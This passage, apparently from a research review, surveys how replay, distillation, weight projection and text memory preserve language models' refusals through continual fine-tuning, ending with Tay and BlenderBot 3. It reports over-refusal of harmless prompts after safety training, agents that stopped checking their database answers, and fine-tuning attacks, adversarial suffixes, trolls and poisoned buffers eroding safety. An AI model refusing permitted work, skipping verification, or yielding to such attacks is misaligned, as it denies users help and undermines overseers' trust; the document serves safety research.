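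Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the refusal direction turned during training, using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. In Mistral, the similarity was 0.976 after distillation and 0.718 after supervised replay, yet the model trained with supervised replay was much safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a similarity of 0.737, close to that of supervised replay, but its attack success rate was 69.6%, compared with 1.0% for supervised replay. A large turn therefore showed that the refusal mechanism had changed, but not whether it had become stronger or weaker.

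The direction could also stop controlling refusals. In tests on 60 harmful requests, removing it from the distilled Llama eliminated 71% of refusals, but removing the corresponding direction from the Llama trained with supervised replay eliminated only 6%. The remaining refusals may have depended on several directions, or on one in another layer, since the researchers examined only one layer per model. Either way, a provider that monitored only this direction could mistake a safer model for a damaged one.

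### How many examples the buffer needs

A few hundred safety examples can greatly reduce harmful answers. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Attack success was 50.7% with 50 examples, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000, so the last 500 made little difference. Bianchi and colleagues likewise found that adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions made answers much less harmful without reducing general ability.

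Preserving refusals can take even fewer examples. In the mathematics test with 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues reduced the dark-replay buffer from 250 examples to 50, and attack success rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Their model had already learned from 10,000 safety examples, and each saved set of logits contained more information than a written refusal. In the SafeAnchor study, however, mixing in 10% safety data worked less well.

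Large supervised buffers can cause over-refusal. When Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 safety examples, one for every ten ordinary examples, their model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that supervised replay of 500 examples, at the same ratio, also raised Mistral's over-refusal. Distillation on the same 500 examples raised it by only five points, so over-refusal does not depend on buffer size alone.

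The amount of new data matters too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes training a model first on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, then on 1,000 to 10,000 more ordinary examples without rehearsal. Harmful answers barely increased with the smallest amounts of new data, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off.

These experiments used at most 20,000 new examples at a time, far fewer than a popular chatbot could collect between releases. If a provider trains on a million conversations, a 5% buffer would need 50,000 safety examples, while a fixed buffer of 250 would equal 0.025% of the new data. The experiments don't show whether the number of examples or their share matters more at that scale. A provider could draw on a small buffer more often to keep its influence constant, but the model might then memorise those particular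 requests.

### Harmless examples in the buffer

Adding refusals to the training mix without adding general data can cause over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports this in a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers expanded their set of harmful requests from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals, but kept the amount of general data fixed, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of helpful answers to such requests. The tests at this stage used only 34 harmless prompts.

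General data cannot always replace harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on ten ordinary task examples for every buffer example and still saw severe over-refusal. When they changed the buffer from 70% harmful and 30% harmless to an even split, Mistral's hard over-refusal rate fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second. They used combined replay for this comparison and ran it on only these two orders.

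*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger benefit from an even split. After training only on hard harmful prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in that style reduced these refusals to 30% to 51%, but raised attack success by three to five points. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied both amounts and reports the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to reduce over-refusal. An even split is thus a sensible starting point, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness varies from model to model.

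Changing how refusals are worded in the safety data can also reduce refusals of harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained some models only on the reasons a request was dangerous, without a statement of refusal. These models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, with or without reasons. The difference persisted as the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. This may be because a stock phrase can follow almost any request, while a reason has to fit the particular danger.

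### Who chooses the examples

Provider staff can choose the buffer's contents by hand, sample them from a public data set or let a program select them. Random sampling is risky if the data set is poor. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. The attack success rate averaged 20.2% without safety data but 59.2% with random examples from the public data set BeaverTails. Random examples from another set, Aegis, lowered the rate to 7.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase with BeaverTails to noisy examples in that set.

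Choosing examples with clear refusals removes much of this risk. Pham and colleagues grouped safety data by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, and found that refusals of harmful requests gave the strongest protection. They then chose examples evenly across categories of harm. With 150 examples, this reduced attack success to 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for random selection. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 6.3% and 7.1%, so careful selection matters most when the buffer is small.

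Zhang and colleagues went further and chose examples that the current model handled badly. In a preliminary test, they paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on requests the model had answered protected all three models better than training on requests it already refused. Their full method, DataRx, measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles its usual pattern for refusing rather than complying. It compares the stored refusal with the model's own answer on this measure and keeps the examples with the largest gap. With BeaverTails, DataRx reduced the attack success rate on Llama to 13.7%, compared with 27.9% for refusals spread evenly across categories. With Aegis, where even random examples worked well, the rates were 4.3% for DataRx and 6.0% for the even spread.

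Supervised replay therefore works best with requests that the current model gets wrong, while distillation needs requests that the approved model gets right, because it will reproduce whatever that model does. A provider using both could keep two lists and update the one for supervised replay after each round of tests.

People still have to decide what the right answers are and which situations to cover. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on safety questions ("How do I break into a house?") was more likely to comply with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than a model whose safety training used instructions. A program that selects from a set of questions cannot add the missing instructions. Filling the buffer with users' conversations would add variety, but the model could also end up rehearsing poisoned examples.

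### Stored and generated examples

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have the original safety data, so it has to use substitute data or have the model generate examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* compares these options in an experiment on general knowledge. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a hardware description language. To generate replay data, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. They also tried substitute text from another model's training data.

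Penalising changes in the model's next-word probabilities nearly eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. But training the model to predict the substitute text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay. Ordinary training made the model learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the penalty only kept its predictions on that text the same. This may help explain why substitute refusals protected GPT-3.5 Turbo so poorly in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, since those refusals were also supervised examples. Nobody has tested whether distillation on the same requests would have worked better.

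Other methods generate instructions and answers instead of free text. In self-synthesised rehearsal, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), the original model is given a few examples and generates new ones in the same style. A later stage refines the answers before replay. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes using the model to reconstruct a whole general-purpose instruction set, then mixing that set with the new data.

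When a model generates its own refusals for training, the data can omit the prompts it handles worst. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B was used to write refusals to harmful political requests. A single attempt failed for about 20% of the prompts, so the data omitted many difficult cases. A method that tried harder when the first attempt failed reduced the share of missing prompts to 0.2%. Training on its output cut unsafe answers on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal, the usual problem with supervised refusals, still rose from 2% to 74% even though the model had written its own examples.

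Whether the model should rewrite stored answers depends on their quality. In the *DataRx* experiments, replacing BeaverTails answers with Llama's own versions cut attack success from 59.2% to 21.5%, but doing the same with the better Aegis answers raised it from 7.5% to 12.2%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Answers that people have checked are worth keeping as written, while poor ones may be better rewritten or discarded.

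### When the buffer goes out of date

Saved logits can become outdated in a way that written answers do not. The original version of dark replay saves logits at different points during training, and Buzzega and colleagues warn that after a sudden change in the data, some may be heavily biased towards earlier tasks. They added the correct labels in DER++ partly to counteract this.

A safety buffer whose logits all come from one approved model avoids this problem but is hard to update when the provider changes a rule. An employee can rewrite the affected answers, but rewriting thousands of logits by hand is impractical. The provider has to train a model to follow the new rule and use it to recalculate the logits. Until then, distillation will pull the model back towards the old rule. Combined replay with updated answers and old logits would train the model towards two different behaviours.

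Logits also take up far more space than text. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 500 answers of 200 tokens each require 3.2 billion numbers, or about 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The provider could avoid storing them by keeping the approved model and recalculating the logits when needed, but this adds computation to each update. If a new model has a different vocabulary, the provider can still use the written answers but not the saved logits.

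Neither Alssum and colleagues nor Ruellan and Benavides-Prado changed the safety rules during training, so their results apply to a buffer whose answers remain correct throughout.

### Privacy

A replay buffer creates a privacy problem when the provider stores real conversations in it instead of writing its own examples. The provider might do this to rehearse cases where users' approval conflicted with good conduct. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of systems that train across many people's devices, warns that attackers could extract sensitive past data from a replay buffer. Rehearsal also trains the model on the same conversation repeatedly, so the model may memorise it. Traces of the conversation would then remain in the weights even after the provider deleted it from the buffer.

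Generated examples reduce how much personal data is stored, but they can still reveal what the model learned from real people. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding noise so that the result depends very little on any one person's data. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) describes earlier uses of differential privacy in continual learning.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a test that replaced stored examples with a noisy statistical summary and generated rehearsal data from it. When the summary was built from 600 examples, the model remained almost as accurate as before, and an attacker trying to tell whether a particular example had been used did no better than chance. With few examples, the noise needed for the privacy guarantee made the summary useless. The method is therefore poorly suited to rare safety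 cases, where a provider may have only a handful of real conversations. Removing names and rewriting those conversations by hand may be more practical, although it offers no mathematical guarantee.

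## Experiments on when and how to consolidate new learning

A replay buffer protects a model only when training draws on it, so a provider also needs a consolidation schedule. Suppose a provider trains a model for 1,000 steps on users' data and can use up to 100 batches of safety examples. It could use one batch every ten steps, group the batches into a few blocks, or save them until a test shows that refusals have weakened. It could also release a second copy of the weights that is updated slowly toward those being trained, or store new learning as text instead of training the model.

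Researchers have tested some of these policies on safety and others only on ordinary tasks.

| Policy | When the model rehearses | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rehearsal | At every training step | Refusals and task skill |
| Rehearsal at intervals | After a set number of steps, or once the weights have moved a set distance | Mostly task skill; refusals for alternating blocks |
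| Rehearsal after a failed test | When a safety score falls too far | Safety, but only in combination with other protections |
| A slow copy of the weights | Usually throughout, while the copy follows the learner | Task skill |
| Text memory with frozen weights | Never | Mostly task skill; one study found weaker refusals |

### Choosing the moment to rehearse

Most safety experiments with replay have used it throughout training. Alssum and colleagues did this for one round of new training and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado for three, while *Lisa* alternated blocks of replay with blocks of new training. These studies used different models, buffers and losses, and none compared how constant and interval replay affect refusals when the amount of replay is the same.

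The best-controlled comparisons of timing measure task skill. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, started from the finding that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, which is why students often review material at growing intervals, such as after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. Counting training steps is a poor substitute for counting days, because one step may change the weights a lot and another hardly at all. The researchers instead added up the distance the weights had moved:

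τ = Σ ‖θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁‖

Distance is the sum of the sizes of the weight changes at each step. One "model day" is the distance the weights move in the first 24 steps of a new task. If each of those steps moves the weights by 0.05, a model day is a distance of 1.2. If later steps move them by only 0.02, the next model day takes 60 steps. In the experiments, the rehearsal due on model day seven came between about step 140 and step 180, depending on the task.

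FOREVER also penalises the model during rehearsal for moving away from the weights it had at the end of the previous task. The penalty is up to three times its usual strength when the weights are changing quickly, and as little as half when they are changing slowly.

The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B on 15 text-generation tasks, one after another, and kept 2% of each task's examples for replay. The table shows results for one task order. The last column shows the average change in score on earlier tasks since the model learned each one.

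| Rehearsal schedule | Average final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Growing gaps, timed by weight movement | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Growing gaps, timed by training steps | 41.3 | −3.9 |
| Equal gaps | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Only at the end of each task | 40.9 | −6.9 |
| Shrinking gaps | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Growing gaps between rehearsals worked best, but they beat equal gaps by only 1.6 points. Removing the penalty on weight changes lowered performance more, by 2.6 points. Equal gaps and end-only rehearsal finished with the same average, although end-only rehearsal caused more forgetting. With end-only rehearsal, the model must therefore have learned each new task better without interruptions, then forgotten more of it. For a live service, end-only rehearsal is acceptable only if the provider never releases a checkpoint saved before the rehearsal.

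Across all task orders, FOREVER scored 42.1, compared with 34.6 for constant mixing and 34.7 for ordinary fixed-interval replay. Timing cannot explain most of FOREVER's lead, because fixed-interval replay scored 40.1 in the single-order test when the researchers combined it with the rest of FOREVER's method.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that weight movement is only an indirect sign of forgetting. It could be a particularly poor guide for refusals, which may depend on a few directions in the weights. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama on harmful examples, it lost most of its refusals within six steps, whereas FOREVER's first rehearsal would have come after 24.

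A program can also search for a good schedule. In *Learn the Time to Learn*, Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang (2022) consider an organisation that has kept all its old data but lacks the computing time to retrain on it. An AI developer with a large archive of safety examples is in much the same position. In their first demonstration, a network learned ten handwritten digits two at a time and could rehearse ten images from the first pair during only one of the later tasks. Average accuracy at the end was highest when it rehearsed them during the last task, so the same ten examples can help more at one time than another. This result doesn't contradict FOREVER, which spreads many rehearsals over each task.

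They then used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out promising sequences of choices. Before each new task, the program chose how much replay memory to give each earlier task. It trained the network with the whole schedule, measured accuracy on all the tasks and used the result to guide its next attempt. The schedules it found could outperform fixed ones, but a live model cannot repeat the same month of conversations to find the best schedule.

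Klasson and colleagues used reinforcement learning on many simulated task sequences to train a separate program that uses the network's current accuracy on each old task to choose which ones to replay. On new task orders and data sets, it could outperform replaying all old tasks equally, without extra computation during training. A safety version could track the model's performance on each category of refusal and replay the weakest ones, but these experiments used only image classifiers.

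### Slow copies and selective updates

Two-speed learners adapt the idea of a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex. Pham, Liu and Hoi (2021), in *DualNet*, paired a fast network that learned specific image tasks with a slow one that learned general visual features without labels. More recent designs usually train one set of weights quickly and make the slow set a running average of it:

slow_new = β × slow_old + (1 − β) × fast

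With β = 0.995, the slow copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the fast one at each step.

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022), in *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, combined this with replay in a method called CLS-ER. It keeps a buffer of old images and two running averages of the working network, one that follows it fairly closely and one that changes more slowly. During replay, the working network is also trained to match the averages' outputs. On the ten kinds of photograph that Buzzega and colleagues used, Arani and colleagues report 66% accuracy with 200 stored images and 87% with 5,120. Buzzega and colleagues' best methods scored 65% and 85%, so the averages added little to a good replay method on this test.

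*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models by freezing the base model and adding two LoRA adapters. The fast adapter trains on new and replayed examples, while the slow adapter keeps a running average of the fast one's weights. Only the slow adapter is used to answer users. A replay buffer stores the examples the model predicted least well. On a sequence of 15 text tasks, the full method scored up to five percentage points above the previous best.

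They also derived a limit on forgetting with three parts: how badly the buffer represents the old data, how noisy the updates are, and how far apart the best weights for different tasks are. The derivation needs correction, because the noise term grows with stronger averaging in the formula but shrinks in the explanation. The third part is still a real limitation, since neither averaging nor rehearsal can reconcile contradictory lessons.

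Averaging can filter out a brief disturbance but only delays a lasting one. Suppose an attack changes the fast weights within six steps. With β = 0.995, the slow copy absorbs at most 3% of the change in that time, so the provider has time to test the fast weights and discard them. If the change persists, the slow copy absorbs about 63% of it after 200 steps and 95% after 600. Value drift comes from feedback that keeps pushing in the same direction, so the slow copy would eventually drift too. These experiments on two-speed learners measured accuracy and did not test whether the delay protects refusals.

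Nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, extends the two-speed idea to several groups of weights that update at different rates. Other researchers limit which weights can change at all. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory layer replaces one ordinary layer. The layer has a million slots and looks up only a few for each word. Simply training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general skills. The researchers instead ranked the slots by

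(share of lookups in the new batch) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)]

where B is the number of batches of general text used for comparison and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that receives 1% of the new lookups scores 0.046 if nine of the general batches used it, and about 0.00001 if 999 did. Training then changes only the highest-ranked slots, 500 of them in the main test.

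After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and 89% when they trained all the weights. To protect refusals, a provider could include safety conversations in the comparison text, so that training would avoid the memory slots those conversations use. This is untested. Most released models have no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting on question-answering and reasoning tests.

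Developers can also protect refusals by leaving out some of the new data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) removes the training examples with the largest gradients, which it finds do the most to reverse safety training. Over a sequence of tasks, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded less than a fifth as often with this filter as with ordinary training. The filter doesn't need rehearsal, but it could remove unusual examples that the model most needs to learn from.

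### SafeAnchor over five domains

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a safety schedule over several rounds of training. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science, with 5,000 examples and three epochs per domain. Their method finds the directions in the weights that safety depends on, keeps new training away from them, and trains the model on safety examples if a test still shows a decline in safety.

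To find the directions, the program takes 500 safety examples, some with refusals and some with helpful answers to harmless requests. It calculates how the probability of each correct answer would change with each adapter weight, then finds the directions in which small changes to the weights would affect these probabilities most. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the total effect. In one set of adapters, each layer had 131,072 weights, so only a tiny part of each layer was protected.

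During training, the program removes the part of each gradient that lies along those directions:

g′ = g − V(Vᵀg)

The columns of V are the protected directions. When the gradients conflict, this is the same correction that A-GEM makes. But SafeAnchor blocks helpful changes along the protected directions as well as harmful ones. With the safety gradient of (2, 1) from the A-GEM example, A-GEM would leave a user gradient of (1, 1) unchanged, whereas SafeAnchor would change it to (−0.2, 0.4).

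Complete blocking made the new tasks harder to learn, so Guo and colleagues let part of the gradient through in layers that mattered less for safety. They also added a small distillation penalty that keeps the model's answers to the safety examples close to those it gave before training on the current domain, so the method includes some rehearsal at every step. But the reference model changes after each domain, so any damage that remains after one domain is carried into the reference model for the next.

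After each domain, the program tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original level, it trains the model for another 200 steps on safety examples mixed with data from the current domain. Finally, it finds the safety directions again and combines them with the old ones. Omitting this last update lowered the score by 5.1 points, even though the directions changed fairly little from one domain to the next.

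The table gives the composite safety score after each domain, where higher is better. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes conflicting gradients, and constant mixing adds 10% safety data to every domain.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Constant mixing | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
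| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor had little effect on task performance. After three domains, its average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, and after five domains its score was slightly higher. Training took about 1.3 times as long. The final safety score varied little when the researchers changed the order of the first three domains, and results on Mistral-7B were similar.

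The method still lost about two points per domain, which is small over five rounds but would be large over fifty if the loss continued at the same rate. One possible cause is the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales each weight's change after projection and can therefore turn an update partly back towards the protected directions. Another possible cause is the curvature effect that Springer and colleagues described.

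Most of the benefit came from projection. After three domains, the score was 44.2 when the directions were found but not protected, and adding projection raised it to 82.4. The distillation penalty then raised it to 83.7, and monitoring with triggered rehearsal raised it to 85.2.

Triggered rehearsal added 1.5 points, but this does not show how well it would work alone, because the researchers added it last, when projection had already prevented most of the damage. It ran only three times in 15 rounds of training. Each rehearsal raised the monitored score by 2.7 points on average. Training for 800 steps instead of 200 added only another 0.3 points and reduced task skill by a further 1.1 points. A stricter trigger of 2% gave a final safety score of 85.8, and a 10% trigger gave 84.3. Results varied by about a point between repeated runs, so these differences are weak evidence for any particular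 threshold.

A trigger based on an average can also miss a serious failure. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss while getting worse on a substantial share of safety prompts. Suppose 20 of the 200 test requests concern malware and the model originally refused all 200. It could start complying with half of the malware requests without its overall refusal rate falling below 95%. A provider would need separate triggers for important categories, with enough test requests in each to distinguish a real decline from chance.

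### Why constant mixing did so badly

Constant mixing looks much worse in SafeAnchor than replay does in other studies. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's supervised replay used 500 safety examples per task, about as many as 10% mixing would add, and left attack success at about 1% after three tasks.

Part of the difference comes from the metric. SafeAnchor's composite score averages the refusal rate, truthfulness on a test of common misconceptions, and freedom from social bias. A model that went from refusing every harmful request to refusing none, with no other change, would lose 33 points. The score fell further than that over five domains, by 40.5 points with constant mixing and 66.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in examples of refusals might do little for truthfulness or bias, so it could preserve many refusals and still leave a low composite score.

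It is also not entirely clear what the published scores measure. Guo and colleagues calculate the refusal-rate threshold, 86.83, from the model's starting composite score, 91.4. Every repair brought the monitored score back above that threshold, yet the average composite score after code training was 85.2. The two scores must therefore be different measures, even though the paper gives the same starting value for both. The method's advantage is clearer in a separate test of refusals alone. After training on three domains, the models were given 100 harmful requests with added strings of characters optimised to defeat refusals. The model trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of them, compared with 49.3% for constant mixing and 31.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

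The safety data may matter even more than the metric. The mixed examples came from BeaverTails, and random examples from that data set made a model less safe in the *DataRx* experiments. Alssum and colleagues instead replayed their models' original safety data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* adds that formulaic refusals are easy to learn but brittle, because they connect many different harmful requests to a narrow set of answers.

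Repeated training makes a moderate loss much larger. With constant mixing, the model lost 8.9 points in the first domain, which might have seemed tolerable in a single-round study, and another six to nine in each later domain. But the number of rounds cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models still refused harmful requests after three rounds. However, those models also refused far more harmless requests. SafeAnchor's composite score does not measure such over-refusal, so its strong results do not rule out the same problem.

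### Leaving new learning in text

A provider can avoid damaging the weights by not updating them. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested how much performance a provider loses this way. They gave agents based on Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in four settings: repairing software, managing files, doing simulated science experiments and correcting database queries. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

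Without any learning, the agents succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the weights raised this to 37.0%, and keeping records of earlier attempts in the prompt raised it to 49.4%. The best combination of the two reached 51.6%. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, but adding reinforcement learning improved the average with all four ways of choosing which records to keep. Self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback, was less reliable. Used alone, it lowered the average to 27.1%.

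Text memory also made the agents careless in some cases. They learned where to find information and stopped looking it up each time, which saved effort. But in the database tasks, they increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking, probably because it rewarded answers that passed an objective test. A reward based on user satisfaction might not have the same effect, since a user may be pleased with an unchecked answer.

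*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested written lessons in a simulated bank's customer service. The models' weights were frozen, and the agents made four attempts at each of 97 tasks. After an attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for similar situations. In one version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Mistral Large's average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when also given corrections. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

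The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback was always correct. The tasks also repeated, so the results show learning about recurring situations more than general improvement. Even so, the lessons were more than saved answers, because each model did better when it read the rules the other had written.

Keeping the weights fixed did not prevent all forgetting. After Mistral Large succeeded at a task using corrections, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% using verdicts alone. A growing collection of rules can contain one that looks relevant but applies to a different situation.

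Text memory also has a consolidation schedule. Tablan and colleagues let agents write rules only after a conversation had ended and the verdict was known, so that confident mistakes made partway through did not enter the memory. A provider could also hold new notes until they pass a safety check. This check is necessary because an agent's own notes can weaken its refusals, as Shao and colleagues found. Neither of the two newer studies tested refusals of harmful requests.

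In an experiment in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), text did much worse than weight updates. An agent based on Qwen3-8B had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent's adapter trained in the background on recent conversations, and the system loaded each new version without interrupting the service. An automatic checker, which users could not influence, supplied the reward.

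The agent followed the rules in 27.2% of tests without learning, 24.1% with earlier examples kept in its prompt, and 43.9% and 49.0% with two standard forms of reinforcement learning. Self-distillation reached 75.2%, doing far better here than in Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests. It lost 4.2 points on earlier scenarios, compared with 8.9 for the version that kept examples in its prompt. Following rules under attack is a safety skill, so this is evidence that weight updates can improve safety when the reward is trustworthy. But the study used only 100 scenarios of one kind and did not measure whether the model kept its other refusals.

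CLaaS keeps recent conversations in a replay buffer and reuses them to learn more from each one. Fallah and colleagues varied how many updates a conversation could stay in the buffer. With one of the standard methods, results improved as this limit rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. At one update every five hours, 25 updates take a little over five days. A provider that holds back new data to check it for poisoning would face a similar time limit, which would depend on the model and the training method.

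A provider can also split new learning between text and weights so that the weights change less. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), an evolving prompt holds some of what the model learns about a task while reinforcement learning updates the weights. On code, mathematics and fact-checking tasks, this combination learned faster than reinforcement learning alone, and the weights stayed closer to those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that staying closer should reduce forgetting. The provider would still have to test the prompt and the weights together.

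## What happened in released systems that learned from their users

Most of the experiments so far used small models, simulated users or data sets fixed in advance. Several companies have also described what happened when they trained public products on real users' behaviour. These accounts cover far more people than any experiment, and some cover many months. But the companies wanted to improve their products, so they mostly measured whether users were pleased and seldom whether refusals lasted.

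### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The BBC news story *Tay* attributed the chatbot's views to "nurture, not nature". Tay became a standard example of a chatbot corrupted by its users.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence about continual learning, because it is unclear whether Tay learned from its users. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) does not say whether conversations changed Tay's weights. It says only that a group of users made a coordinated attack on a vulnerability the company had overlooked, and it does not describe the vulnerability. eWeek's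 *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users, which a program can do without learning anything, and went on to write offensive messages of its own.

Microsoft's Tay chatbot is better evidence about the limits of testing before release. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Microsoft was still unprepared for a crowd of hostile users on Twitter.

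### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Six years later Meta put a chatbot with 175 billion weights on a public website for American adults, partly to study learning from users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) call this continual learning in *BlenderBot 3*, but they explain in a footnote that they train the model in large successive batches and never update it during use. Users could rate each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it.

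Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met this test. Paid raters judged 23% of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the chatbot's. Users had behaved much better during a small advertising campaign before the press coverage. A trial with early users can therefore lead a developer to expect better data than later users will provide.

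The ratings were also unreliable. Paid raters approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, but also of 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical and 46% of those marked as inappropriate.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested how much bad ratings matter by training a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. They used 200 labelled messages from about 20 simulated users. In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers then tried to filter out the trolls with a program that trains on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest and repeats this until it has checked every label. The program can then drop labels that disagree with its predictions, users whose labels disagree too often, or both.

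The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test data. The last column gives the rate when trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who label unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
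| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users as well as labels worked well against ordinary trolls, because people who give one bad label tend to give more. Against the trolls in the last column, all three filters made the classifier worse than it was with no filter. These trolls are the closest match to a user who approves of dangerous answers, because they never supply a correctly labelled example of the same kind that could expose them. Ju and colleagues did not study whether such errors grow over repeated rounds of learning.

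Filtering by user helped only a little on BlenderBot's real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether people would consider a reply good, and the filter raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgements from paid raters reached 88.8%, although users had supplied about 94,000 ratings. Paid raters also labelled the test data, which somewhat favours the second model, but collecting careful judgements still improved accuracy far more than filtering the users' ratings.

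Meta used the combined data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, over three rounds. The share of its replies that paid raters considered good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share they considered inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These figures come from conversations the researchers had screened for safety. They tested a smaller version of the model, with three billion weights, on harder conversations. In the table, a reward model scores the quality of the replies, and a classifier rates their safety in the most adversarial conversations.

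| Training | Replies scored as good | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Trained on feedback | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Feedback, plus one fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Feedback, plus varied safe replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Feedback, plus varied safe replies that training discourages in harmless conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

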